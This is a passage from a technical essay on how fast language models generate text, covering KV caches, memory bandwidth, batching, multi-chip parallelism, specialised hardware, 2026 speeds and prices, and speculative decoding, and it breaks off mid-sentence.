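Even if all answers were equally long, some chips would still have to wait. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that the trainer cannot start until the answers are complete, and the next answers cannot start until the trainer has finished its update. Asynchronous systems generate answers and train at the same time, usually on separate chips. According to *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), some load new parameters while an answer is being written, and others write a long answer in parts over several iterations. In *COPC* (2026), asynchronous training ran 1.7 times as fast as a synchronous version.

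An asynchronous trainer, like the brain simulator OACM, computes ahead without waiting for all its input, but unlike OACM it does not go back and correct its mistakes. It learns from answers written by an older version of the model, although the usual learning method assumes that the current version wrote them. An answer's staleness is the number of updates made since the version that wrote it. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) explains that part of the staleness builds up while the model is writing and part while the finished answer waits for the trainer. In that paper's experiments, allowing older answers slowed early learning.

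Very stale answers can also make training fail. In *GAC* (2026), synchronous training of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, reached an average accuracy of 53.8% on seven reasoning benchmarks. With a staleness of 16 updates, existing methods for correcting the mismatch scored four to five points lower, while the paper's own method reached 53.7%. With a staleness of 32, training without any correction collapsed. *Stale but Stable* (2026) also found that instability grows with staleness, and it counters this by limiting how much the stalest tokens can change the model. The correction in *COPC* still improved results at a staleness of 64. These methods make asynchronous training more practical, but the evidence for each comes from its own developers.

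Any limit on how stale an answer can be also limits the speed of training, unless the system discards long answers. If an answer takes 400 seconds to write and may be at most 16 updates old when the trainer uses it, the trainer can make only 16 updates in that time, or one every 25 seconds. Raising the limit to 64 would allow one about every six seconds. Training faster under the same limit requires the chips to write each answer in less time.

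## What happens when a model generates one token

A language model answers a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt in one forward pass. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer and needs another forward pass for each new token.

### Prefill and decode

The prompt already exists, so a chip can process all the prompt's tokens together, as it does with training texts. At the last position, the forward pass gives a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks one of these tokens, usually with some randomness, as the first token of the answer.

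During decoding, each chosen token becomes part of the next pass's input, so the passes must run one after another and long answers take much longer than long prompts. In *SLIM*, Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2026) timed prompt processing and decoding for Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. Longer prompts increased the total time only modestly, but requests for 2,048 tokens of output took 26 seconds, nearly all of it spent on decoding.

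### The KV cache

Each new token depends on all earlier ones through attention. In every layer, the model calculates two lists of numbers for each token, called a key and a value. It compares the new token with the keys of the earlier tokens to determine how much of each value to use.

An earlier token's keys and values do not change when the text gets longer, because no token attends to later ones. The chip can therefore store them in memory, in the KV cache, and calculate keys and values only for the new token. Without the cache, it would have to process the entire text again at every step. For a 1,000-token answer, that would mean processing about 500,000 tokens instead of 1,000, even with a very short prompt.

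The cache grows with every token in the prompt and the answer. The space for one token is

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Attention consists of several parallel parts called heads, and KV heads are those with their own keys and values. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 8 KV heads each, and each key or value has 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, each token takes up about 131,000 bytes. A text of 2,048 tokens needs 0.27 gigabytes, and one of about 122,000 tokens needs 16 gigabytes, as much as the model's parameters. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) puts the cache for 128,000 tokens at about 20 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with one byte per number.

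The chip has to read the whole cache for each new token, so the time per token increases as the text gets longer.

### The speed limit on one chip

For short texts, the cache is small enough to ignore. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, then calculates the time per token on a single chip as

token time = max(bytes of parameters / memory bandwidth, 2 × parameters × batch size / arithmetic rate)

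The batch size is the number of answers the chip is writing at the same time. The first term is the time it takes to read the parameters from memory, and the second is the time it takes to do one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each answer. Generating a token takes only as long as the longer of the two, because a chip can read the next parameters while it multiplies with the current ones.

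A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so it needs 4.8 milliseconds to read all the parameters, which it must do for each token. The arithmetic for each token takes only 16 microseconds at the chip's peak rate of 989 trillion operations per second. Reading time therefore limits the chip to at most about 209 tokens per second when it generates a single answer. With one byte per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model could generate at most 48 tokens per second on the same chip, according to Ali and colleagues.

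In prefill, each time the chip reads a parameter, it uses it for every token in the prompt. Processing a 2,048-token prompt takes about 33 milliseconds at the peak arithmetic rate. Generating 2,048 tokens requires the same number of multiplications with the parameters, but it takes at least 9.8 seconds because the chip has to read all the parameters 2,048 times.

### Measured speeds

Real systems can be much slower than this limit. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (May 2026), Chen measured how fast four Nvidia chips write a single answer with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With a context of 2,048 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 took 16.1 milliseconds per token (62 tokens per second). The calculated minimum, including the cache, was 4.9 milliseconds (205 tokens per second).

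With another of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B, the H100 reached only 27% of its peak bandwidth, while the L4, a cheaper chip, reached 81% of its own. The H100 was therefore only 3.7 times as fast as the L4, although it can read memory 11 times as fast.

Chen attributes the H100's low share mainly to launch overhead. A forward pass of this model runs about 280 small programs on the chip, and an ordinary processor has to start each one. Starting them takes about as long for a fast chip as for a slow one, so a fast chip spends a larger fraction of its time waiting.

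To test this explanation, Chen used CUDA Graphs, an Nvidia feature that records the sequence of programs once and then replays it with a single command. Averaged over ten sessions, this reduced the time per token on the H100 from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds. On the L4, which spends most of its time reading memory, the same change reduced the time by only 3%.

Launch overhead explains only part of the gap. Removing it saved 3 milliseconds, but the H100 had been about 10 milliseconds above the minimum. The gap also grew with the length of the text, which a fixed overhead cannot explain. For Llama 3.1 8B without CUDA Graphs, the gap was about 11 milliseconds at 2,048 tokens and 21 milliseconds at 16,384. The tests ran in PyTorch, a general-purpose software library. Systems built for serving many users may come closer to the minimum.

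Chen's tests on the L4 also show that the speedup from compressing a model depends heavily on the software. Storing parameters in about four bits instead of 16 should make reading them almost four times as fast. One program designed for this type of chip cut the time per token from 62.3 to 17.4 milliseconds, but two other methods cut it only to 59.4 and 45.2 milliseconds.

### Sharing each read among many users

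A chip that writes several answers together reads the parameters only once per step for all of them, so its total output rises almost free of charge until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Setting the two terms in Erdil's formula equal gives the batch size at which this happens:

best batch size = bytes per parameter × arithmetic rate / (2 × memory bandwidth)

For 16-bit parameters on an H100, this is about 295. The chip could then generate 295 answers at once, each at 209 tokens per second, for a total of about 61,800 tokens per second. Doubling the number of answers would halve the speed of each and leave the total unchanged.

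The number of parameters cancels out of the formula, so the best batch size is the same for small and large models. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, need larger batches. In a large batch, different users' tokens use different experts, so the chips must read nearly all the experts, but each expert processes only a few of the tokens. In Patel's *Reiner Pope*, a recorded lecture, the chip designer Reiner Pope estimates that the batch must grow by the ratio of total to active parameters. A model that uses an eighth of its parameters for each token would need to generate about 2,400 answers at once. Pope says that serving users one at a time can cost a thousand times as much per token as serving them in large batches.

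Requests that arrive at different times can share a batch, because the software can remove finished answers and add new requests between decoding steps. Pope compares this to a train that leaves every 20 milliseconds whether or not it is full, so a request that misses one train waits at most 20 milliseconds for the next.

In Chen's measurements on an H100, batching four answers instead of generating one increased each answer's time per token from 11.8 to 14.75 milliseconds. The chip produced 3.2 times as many tokens per second, but each answer was written about 20% more slowly.

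### Where batching stops helping

All users share the model's parameters, but each has a separate KV cache. A larger batch therefore means more data to read at every step. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* adds this to the formula:

step time = batch size × cache size / memory bandwidth + max(bytes of parameters / memory bandwidth, 2 × parameters × batch size / arithmetic rate)

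The table applies both formulas to an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. The last two columns are based on each user having a 2,048-token text and a cache the size of Llama 3.1 8B's. All speeds are theoretical maximums in tokens per second.

| Users | Speed per user, without caches | Total, without caches | Speed per user, with caches | Total, with caches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
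| 1 | 209 | 209 | 206 | 206 |
| 10 | 209 | 2,090 | 179 | 1,790 |
| 100 | 209 | 20,900 | 78 | 7,800 |
| 200 | 209 | 41,900 | 48 | 9,600 |
| 295 | 209 | 61,800 | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| 590 | 105 | 61,800 | Does not fit | Does not fit |

With 100 users, the caches take up 27 gigabytes, more than the model itself. Doubling the users to 200 then raises total output by less than a quarter. The memory is full at about 238 users, or about 59 with texts of 8,192 tokens. Even with unlimited memory, total output would level off at about 10,400 tokens per second, a sixth of the maximum without caches.

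A full memory also sets a rough minimum speed for each user. In one step, the chip reads at most everything in its memory, which takes an H100 about 24 milliseconds at peak bandwidth. At that rate, each answer grows by about 42 tokens per second. Pope also derives his 20 milliseconds between trains by dividing a chip's memory capacity by its bandwidth.

Recasens and colleagues measured activity inside H100 chips as throughput leveled off. The chips had 64 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1.62 terabytes per second, about half the bandwidth of the chip in the table. Without caches, arithmetic would become the limit on such a chip at about 610 users. In their tests, throughput started to level off above about 64 users, when attention, which has to read the caches, began to take up more of the decoding time than the rest of the model's calculations.

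With prompts and answers of 256 tokens each, attention in Mistral-7B used 28% of the memory bandwidth with 4 users, 68% with 34 and 92% with 258. Even with 258 users, it performed fewer than 6 trillion operations per second, less than 1% of the chip's peak. Longer prompts also raised bandwidth use, which reached 87% with 4 users and prompts of 16,384 tokens.

Serving more users at once does not make attention more efficient, because the number of operations per byte read stays the same. In Mistral-7B, four attention heads share each set of keys and values. Each stored number takes two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition per head, so the model performs four operations per byte. Recasens and colleagues measured between 3.8 and 4.0 operations per byte at every batch size and text length. Their chip would have needed about 600 to keep its arithmetic units busy.

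Engineers can raise the plateau by making the cache smaller. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates the effect for Llama 2 13B on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips, with texts of 8,192 tokens. In the original model, every attention head has its own keys and values, so the chips have room for about 16 users and can write at most 788 tokens per second in total. If five heads shared each set of keys and values, they would have room for 64 users and could write up to 3,757 tokens per second. Later Llama models share keys and values between heads.

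Decoding leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. With chunked prefill, the software uses this capacity to process other users' prompts in pieces alongside the decoding steps. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models this for Kimi K2.6, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, throughput rises with the number of users up to about 870. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit, and additional users only make each answer slower. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, throughput stops rising at about 130 users because attention takes much more arithmetic per token.

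### Adding copies of the model

Erdil recommends sending further requests to other copies of the model once a chip has reached its best batch size. A larger batch would slow every answer without making tokens cheaper, while a new copy can serve its users at full speed.

Copies of a model do not need to exchange data while they generate text, so they avoid the synchronisation latency that limits brain simulations and the speed gained by splitting one answer across chips. Each copy needs only its own memory for the parameters and caches, and software to assign it requests. Throughput therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of copies, provided there are enough requests to keep every copy busy and the software distributes them evenly.

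Epoch AI relied on this independence to estimate how much text the world's chips could produce. It adjusted its model of a single rack to match 111 benchmark runs, in which the chips appeared to use only about 30% of their memory bandwidth, partly because they spent time communicating with each other. It then multiplied one rack's output by the number of racks sold, about 48,000 by the end of 2025. These racks could generate about 20 billion tokens per second running Kimi K2.6 with prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000. Each user would get at least 35 tokens per second.

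Text generation therefore does scale with more hardware for a service with many users, despite the common claim that it does not. That claim is much closer to the truth for a single answer, which extra copies of the model do not speed up. The same applies to an AI agent that has to read the result of one action before it decides on the next. Ali and colleagues point out that batching does not speed up such a sequence and often slows it down.

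A company can make answers faster by putting fewer users in each batch, but each token then costs more. In the table, going from 200 users to 10 makes each answer 3.7 times as fast. But the chip produces less than a fifth as many tokens in total, so each one costs more than five times as much. Some companies offer a "fast mode" that writes 2.5 times as fast for six times the price, and Pope thinks smaller batches are the main reason this is possible.

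He thinks a "slow mode" would save little, because the chip still has to read each user's cache and do each user's arithmetic. Even a user who paid for the whole chip could get at most 209 tokens per second in ordinary decoding, because the chip would still have to read all 16 gigabytes for every token. A faster answer requires a smaller model, fewer bytes per parameter or more memory bandwidth, which several chips can provide together.

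## How far more chips can speed up one answer

An H100 needs about 42 milliseconds to read the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-parameter model with two bytes per parameter, so even if its memory could hold the model, the chip could write at most 24 tokens per second. With tensor parallelism, ten chips can read the model in 4.2 milliseconds, but they have to combine their partial results several times in every layer.

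Adding chips therefore reduces the time spent reading from memory but, with common methods of exchanging data, increases the time chips spend waiting for each other. Beyond a certain number of chips, adding more makes the answer slower.

### The best number of chips

Erdil derives this number from a simple model of the time per token:

1. In each layer, four matrix multiplications have to run one after another. Two belong to attention and two to the feedforward part, which processes each token separately. An exchange follows each multiplication, so a model with 80 layers needs 320 exchanges per token.
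2. With many chips, it is most efficient to cut each matrix both lengthwise and crosswise. For example, 64 chips hold an 8-by-8 grid of blocks. Each chip then only has to combine its results with the seven others that work on the same part of the output. In general, √N of the N chips take part in each exchange.
3. In a ring of √N chips, each of the two trips round the ring takes √N − 1 hops. Erdil assumes 1 microsecond per hop, about the best that Nvidia's standard library allows.
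4. The reading takes 1/N of the time that one chip would need.

Together, these steps give

token time = layers × exchanges per layer × 2 µs × (√N − 1) + bytes of parameters / (N × memory bandwidth)

The formula leaves out arithmetic, which takes far less time than reading when the chips write a single answer. For the 70-billion-parameter model on H100s, the results are as follows:

| Chips | Exchanges (ms) | Reading (ms) | Tokens per second |
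|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 41.8 | 24 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 10.4 | 90 |
| 8 | 1.17 | 5.2 | 156 |
| 26 | 2.62 | 1.6 | 236 |
| 100 | 5.76 | 0.4 | 162 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 0.04 | 51 |

Eight chips generate the answer 6.5 times as fast as one. More than tripling the hardware, from 8 chips to 26, increases the speed by only 50%, and 100 chips are hardly faster than 8.

The best number of chips is the one at which a small change no longer affects the token time. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives

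best N = (reading time on one chip / (layers × exchanges per layer × 1 µs))^(2/3)

In the example, the reading takes 41.8 milliseconds and the denominator is 0.32 milliseconds. The ratio is 131, and 131^(2/3) is about 26.

Larger models gain more from extra chips, because there is more data to read between exchanges among the chips. Erdil calculates a maximum of 966 tokens per second on 11 chips for Llama 3 8B, and 86 tokens per second on 79 chips for Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. Llama runs less than five times as fast as on a single chip, while PaLM runs about 28 times as fast as it would on one chip with enough memory.

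This limit would not exist if exchanges between chips took no time. Steinhardt calculated in 2022 that eight times as many chips could make generation four times as fast at twice the cost per token, and that engineers could repeat this step indefinitely. In a summary of his model, Erdil says latency is the reason companies do not serve language models much faster. Network bandwidth becomes the main limit only when the chips exchange more than about 10 megabytes at a time, which would require batches of 500 or more answers per chip.

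### Bandwidth, latency and the shape of the model

In the example with 26 chips, exchanges take 62% of the time. Faster memory therefore helps less than it would on a single chip. For a large model on the best number of chips, the token time is roughly proportional to

(exchange latency)^(2/3) × (reading time on one chip)^(1/3)

Doubling the memory bandwidth would raise the speed by about a quarter, and halving the latency would raise it by more than half. The full formula gives similar results for the 70-billion-parameter model, whose maximum speed rises from 236 tokens per second to 310 with twice the bandwidth, or to 364 with half the latency.

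Recent chips have improved mainly in bandwidth. Zyphra, an AI company, puts both Nvidia's B200 and AMD's MI355X at roughly 8 terabytes per second, 2.4 times the H100's bandwidth. One such chip could run the example at 57 tokens per second instead of 24. But the fastest group, which now has 14 chips, would reach 333 tokens per second, only 1.4 times the maximum with H100s.

The shortest token time also depends on the model's shape. Doubling the number of layers doubles it, because there are twice as many parameters to read and twice as many exchanges between chips. Doubling the width of the layers quadruples the number of parameters but increases the shortest token time by only about 60%, because the number of exchanges stays the same. Some models, including PaLM, calculate attention and the feedforward part of a layer in parallel, which can cut the exchanges per layer from four to two.

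Larger models usually have both more and wider layers, and Erdil derives the rule of thumb that the maximum speed falls with the square root of the number of parameters. Google's measurements fit this closely. PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters needed at least 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. The largest has 67.5 times as many parameters as the smallest and took 8 times as long per token. Under the rule it would take 8.2 times as long, the square root of 67.5.

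Real services were slower than the formula's maximum. In 2024, the fastest service on Nvidia chips that Erdil found wrote about 150 tokens per second with Llama 3 70B, compared with his maximum of 234. One reason is that an exchange also has a fixed starting time. From the code of Nvidia's library, Erdil derives a more precise estimate for exchanges that follow a tree of connections instead of a ring:

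exchange time = 6.8 µs + 1.2 µs × (chips per server − 1) + 10 µs × log₂(servers)

This estimate counts only the chips and servers that exchange data. Under it, the 70-billion-parameter model reaches its maximum of about 140 tokens per second on 16 H100s in two servers, and 64 H100s are no faster than 8. Companies now build racks in which 72 chips share fast links because exchanging data between servers takes so much longer than within one.

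For simplicity, Erdil leaves out that chips could load parameters for the next multiplication into their caches while they wait for an exchange, which makes the formula too pessimistic. One layer of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 1.75 gigabytes, so 35 chips with 50 megabytes of cache each could hold a whole layer. Erdil also assumes short texts. With long ones, the chips have to read the KV cache as well, which takes extra time.

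### Exchanges of constant length

The best number of chips depends on how quickly exchanges between chips slow down as the group grows. Meta (2025) says these exchanges can take up to 30% of a request's time. It describes a method in which each chip reads the partial results directly from the other chips' memory and adds them up itself, which keeps latency from growing with the number of chips. The chips have to move much more data in total, so the method suits small messages, such as those in text generation.

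If an exchange took 1.5 microseconds among any number of chips, the 70-billion-parameter model would run at about 480 tokens per second on 26 H100s, 1,110 on 100 and 1,920 on 1,000. Adding chips would always increase the speed, but never beyond 2,080 tokens per second, because the 320 exchanges for each token would take 0.48 milliseconds.

LIMINAL, the performance model behind Nvidia's limit study, includes this assumption for large groups, so it predicts speedups at chip counts where Erdil's formula predicts slowdowns. For Llama 3 405B with a text of about 4,000 tokens, it predicts 86 tokens per second on 8 chips, 290 on 32 and 776 on 128. Speed rises 3.4-fold from 8 to 32 chips and 2.7-fold from 32 to 128.

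These figures also imply a maximum speed. On 8 chips a token takes 11.6 milliseconds, almost all of it spent reading. On 128 chips the reading would take a sixteenth of that, about 0.7 milliseconds, but a token takes 1.3 milliseconds. The other 0.6 milliseconds or so is waiting, which more chips do not shorten. Under the same assumptions, no number of these chips could write more than about 1,800 tokens per second.

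*Serving Intelligence*, a later Nvidia talk by Sankaralingam, gives revised figures and adds newer models. All the figures are for idealised chips with HBM3, the type of memory in the H100. The last column shows the chips' total output when they serve as many users as possible and each then gets 42 tokens per second.

| Model | Parameters used per token | One answer, 8 chips | One answer, 128 chips | Many answers, 128 chips |
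|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 68 billion | 381 | 2,100 | 26,000 |
| Llama 3 405B | 402 billion | 80 | 780 | 16,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61 billion | 522 | 2,400 | 114,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 43 billion | Does not fit | 2,600 | 111,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5 billion | 3,200 | 5,000 | 115,000 |

The largest revision is for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model. The earlier version of LIMINAL gave only 661 tokens per second on 128 chips, because it counted reading every expert for every token. The new figure of 2,400 fits a calculation that counts reading only the parameters each token uses.

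Mixture-of-experts models are fast for their size, but they gain less from additional chips. Sixteen times as many chips speed up Llama 3 405B, a dense model, almost tenfold, DeepSeek-V3 4.6 times and GPT-OSS-120B only 1.6 times. The less data the chips have to read for each token, the sooner exchanges between them take up most of the time as chips are added.

Real systems do not reach these speeds. One matrix multiplication from Llama 3 405B took 736 microseconds on an H100, while LIMINAL predicted 146. The LIMINAL paper attributes much of the difference to launch overhead and to data that the chip did not fetch early enough. LIMINAL's predicted speeds were also 1.6 to 2.3 times those from a detailed simulation of a commercial chip. But the paper reports an average error of only 7.6% for language models on existing hardware, so LIMINAL's accuracy seems to depend heavily on the system.

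For 128 chips, LIMINAL shows large gains in speed from memory with two to four times the bandwidth of HBM3. Beyond that, faster memory helps less, because synchronisation latency mostly determines the speed.

At 10,000 tokens per second, a model would have 100 microseconds for each token. Llama 3 405B has 126 layers, so each layer would have to finish all its reading, arithmetic and exchanges between chips in about 0.8 microseconds. A single exchange of 1.5 microseconds takes longer than that. The first version of the LIMINAL study concluded that reaching 10,000 tokens per second would require both better hardware and algorithms that offer more parallelism and need less memory and arithmetic. Speculative decoding, which can produce several tokens in one forward pass, is one approach.

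Sankaralingam is more optimistic and says that established technologies can "easily" reach 5,000 tokens per second. Among the models in the table, only GPT-OSS-120B reaches that speed, and it uses just 5 billion parameters per token. Sankaralingam thinks reaching 50,000 to 100,000 tokens per second would require new algorithms and more flexible hardware.

### The price of speed

According to Sankaralingam's figures, 128 chips can write one DeepSeek-V3 answer at 2,400 tokens per second, or about 2,700 answers at once at 42 tokens per second each. Writing many answers produces almost 48 times as many tokens per second, so each token of the single fast answer costs almost 48 times as much if the chips cost the same per hour. For Llama 3 405B, the factor is about 20.

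Most of this loss of efficiency comes from the last few percent of speed. Sankaralingam estimates that a system can become more than five times as efficient if each answer is 5 to 10% slower. In the earlier version of the study, slowing Llama 3 70B by 7%, from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second, allowed nearly 30 times as many tokens for the same electricity. When a system serves more users at once, they share both the fixed time that chips take to exchange data and each reading of the parameters.

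Erdil's simple formula suggests an even smaller premium, but he considers the result unrealistic because the formula assumes unlimited network bandwidth. It implies that, at the best batch size, the highest possible speed costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest speed. In practice, the messages between chips grow with the number of answers in the batch. For 100 answers and a model that represents each token with 10,000 numbers, this adds about 16 microseconds to each exchange between the chips in a server, compared with about 8 microseconds for the exchange itself in the 26-chip example. Fast services therefore need smaller batches, which make their tokens more expensive.

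SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, publishes an open-source benchmark of this trade-off called InferenceX. It compares total throughput with the speed each user receives, which the firm calls interactivity.

The speed of a single answer can be far lower than total throughput. LMSYS (2026), an organisation that develops software for running language models, tested Kimi K3, one of the largest open models. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, so it needs a group of GPUs. A single answer reached about 113 tokens per second without speculative decoding. LMSYS reports 2,633 tokens per second per GPU in a setup for high throughput, which means that one GPU there handles more than 20 times as many tokens per second as the entire group does when it writes one answer.

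A larger group of chips can also lower costs if it has enough users. On 8 chips, DeepSeek-V3's parameters fill most of the memory and leave little room for users' caches. A larger group has room for more caches, so more answers can share each reading of the parameters. In Sankaralingam's figures for the model, 8 chips produce 1,800 tokens per second in total, at 63 per user, while 128 chips produce 114,000, at 42 per user. That is about 63 times the total output from 16 times as many chips.

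### Chips with the parameters in on-chip memory

A GPU keeps a model's parameters in memory chips beside the processor. Some companies instead keep them on the processor chip, in SRAM, the fast memory that ordinary processors use for caches. LIMINAL assumes that such a chip can read about 120 terabytes per second, 30 times as much as a chip with HBM3.

SRAM takes up a lot of space, so each chip can hold only a small part of a large model. The Graphcore chips that set the record for the cortical microcircuit also rely on SRAM and have about 0.9 gigabytes each. Sankaralingam estimates that DeepSeek-V3 needs about 650 gigabytes of memory for a single user, which would take more than 700 of these chips.

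With so many chips, the network determines the speed. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would need 156 chips with 0.9 gigabytes each. Together they could read all its parameters in less than 10 microseconds. But by Erdil's formula, exchanging data in a ring would take more than 7 milliseconds per token, so the chips would generate only about 136 tokens per second, fewer than 26 H100s would. To reach 1,000 tokens per second, they would have to finish each of the 320 exchanges per token in about 3 microseconds.

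Groq, a company that designs such chips, therefore developed its own network. In its first generation, the chips worked in step, and data took only a few hops between chips. The system arranged the chips in long pipelines, with different layers on different chips. This reduces the number of exchanges, but for a single answer the stages must do their reading one after another. Erdil considers pipelines on GPUs inefficient for fast answers, but chips with very little memory may have no alternative.

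Nvidia now sells a third-generation system, the Groq 3 LPX. StorageReview reports that the system is in full production with 256 chips per rack, and that Nvidia combines it with Vera Rubin GPU racks. According to Jon Peddie Research, the Groq 3 LPX uses tensor parallelism, which lets many chips work on the same layer of the model at once to produce one answer.

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, measured 3,431 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on this system with a 100,000-token prompt. With a 10,000-token prompt, the median was 3,382, so the longer prompt did not slow the system down. Nvidia reports a median of 4,767 tokens per second on programming tasks. Ordinary decoding is as fast for code as for prose, so this higher speed suggests that the system also produces several tokens per pass when the text is predictable.

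Wafer-scale chips shorten the exchanges in another way. Manufacturers normally make many chips on one disc of silicon, called a wafer, and then cut them apart. Cerebras leaves the wafer whole, so its processors can exchange data over short wires in the silicon instead of through cables and switches. In late 2024, the company announced that Artificial Analysis had measured its system running Llama 3.1 405B at 969 tokens per second, 12 times as fast as the best result on GPUs.

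At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes. If the system read all 810 gigabytes for each token, it needed a memory bandwidth of about 785 terabytes per second, which is the combined bandwidth of 234 H100s. With speculative decoding, it would have needed less.

The Nvidia limit study compared these technologies for Llama 3 70B with short texts. At very high speeds, a wafer-scale chip with optimised exchanges produced at least ten times as many tokens as ordinary chips for the same electricity. At low speeds, it was nearly ten times less cost-effective than they were, so a provider that mainly wants cheap tokens has little reason to buy such hardware. Long texts are also a problem because their caches must share the chip's small memory with the parameters.

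Engineers can also build the parameters permanently into a chip's circuits. The chip then does not have to read them, so the time per token depends on the arithmetic, the attention caches and any transfers between chips. If the model is too large for one chip, engineers can place different layers on different chips. Because there are no parameters to read, this arrangement no longer leaves memory bandwidth unused, and the chips do not have to exchange data several times per layer. But each chip can run only the model it was made for, so a new version requires new chips.

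### Speeds and prices in 2026

Providers increasingly sell the same model at several speeds. *The Economics of LLM Inference*, a February 2026 blog post by mlechner, puts cheap services with large batches at about 30 to 80 tokens per second and more expensive ones at over 100. In the same month, Anthropic introduced a faster version of Claude Opus 4.6, which, according to the post, is about 2.5 times as fast as the standard version and costs three times as much. This is half the premium that Reiner Pope mentions in his lecture for a fast mode with the same gain in speed.

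Smaller batches, Pope's explanation, would be enough to make such an offer possible. In the earlier calculation for an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100, reducing the number of users from 200 to 45 makes each answer 2.5 times as fast and each token 1.8 times as expensive. Either premium would cover the higher cost per token. However, Anthropic does not disclose the size of its models, and its actual costs may be very different.

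mlechner estimates that specialised hardware from Groq and Cerebras often generates text 5 to 10 times as fast as an H100 running the same model, at a higher price. OpenAI runs a version of its programming model Codex on Cerebras hardware at 1,000 tokens per second.

GPUs can reach similar speeds with some models. NVIDIA reports that Artificial Analysis measured over 1,000 tokens per second for one user of Llama 4 Maverick on a server with eight Blackwell GPUs. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 15 billion for each token, according to Sankaralingam's table of models. GMagazine describes a fast mode for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro that also exceeds 1,000 tokens per second on eight GPUs, about ten times the speed of the standard version at three times the price. Xiaomi changed both the model and the software for this mode and stores the experts with only four bits per parameter,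 so the gain does not come from smaller batches alone.

| Model | Parameters | Hardware | Tokens per second for one answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis, in Jon Peddie Research |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 8 Blackwell GPUs | Over 1,000 | Artificial Analysis, in NVIDIA |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro, fast mode | Not stated | 8 GPUs | Over 1,000 | GMagazine |
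| Codex | Not disclosed | Cerebras | 1,000 | mlechner |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | Cerebras | 969 | Artificial Analysis, in Cerebras |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | GPUs | 113, or 423 with speculative decoding | LMSYS |

The independent measurements are more reliable than the other figures, but even they are hard to compare. The systems may use different numerical precision and forms of speculative decoding, and the Llama results are older than the rest. The fastest system in the table also runs the smallest model, so its speed does not show that a model with trillions of parameters could run at 3,000 tokens per second.

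Cerebras charged 12 dollars per million output tokens for Llama 3.1 405B. At 969 tokens per second, an hour of continuous output would have cost about 42 dollars.

Speeds of thousands of tokens per second make little difference to a person reading an answer, but they can save an AI agent time if it has to write many long texts one after another. Jon Peddie Research calculates that 5,000 tokens take 50 seconds at 100 tokens per second and about 1.5 seconds at 3,431. An agent that wrote 100 texts of that length in sequence would spend 83 minutes writing at the lower speed and less than two and a half minutes at the higher one, plus the time its tools take to respond.

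## Producing several tokens per step

Ordinary decoding takes one forward pass per token. Several methods produce more than one token per pass by using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle. Once a chip has read the parameters for a single answer, it can often process five positions in about the same time as one.

### Speculative decoding

A language model can check an existing text in a single pass, as it does in training. In speculative decoding, a small, fast draft model supplies a text for the large model to check:

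1. The draft model writes k tokens, one after another.
2. The large model processes all k tokens in one forward pass. This gives its own probabilities for each of these positions and for the position after them.
3. The software goes through the draft from left to right. If a token has probability q under the draft model and p under the large model, the software keeps it with probability min(1, p/q).
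4. At the first rejection, the software discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token. To do so, it subtracts the draft model's probabilities from the large model's, sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. If it has kept all k tokens, it draws one more from the large model's probabilities for the next position.

Suppose the draft model gives "cat" a probability of 80% and "dog" 20%, while the large model gives them 60% and 40%. The software always keeps "dog" but keeps "cat" only three times out of four, because 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. "Cat" therefore enters the text with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%. In 20% of cases, the software rejects "cat" and writes "dog" instead, which raises "dog" from 20% to 40%. These are exactly the large model's probabilities, so a poor draft model slows the method without making the text worse.

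In *Speculative Decoding*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the method in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. They found that outputs could still differ slightly from those of ordinary decoding because of rounding differences in the chips' arithmetic. Such differences also appear in ordinary decoding when the batch size changes.

Let α be the probability that the software keeps a draft token after keeping all the earlier ones. In the example, α is 0.8. Each round produces at least one token, because even a rejection leads to a replacement. A second token requires one accepted draft token, a third requires two, and so on. If α is the same at every position and independent of earlier acceptances, the expected number of tokens per pass of the large model is

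1 + α + α² + … + α^k = (1 − α^(k+1)) / (1 − α)

With α = 0.8 and k = 4, the average is 3.36. Each extra draft token raises it by less than the one before, and at this α it can't exceed 5, however long the draft.

Drafting also takes time. If a pass of the draft model takes a fraction c of the time of a large-model pass, the speedup is

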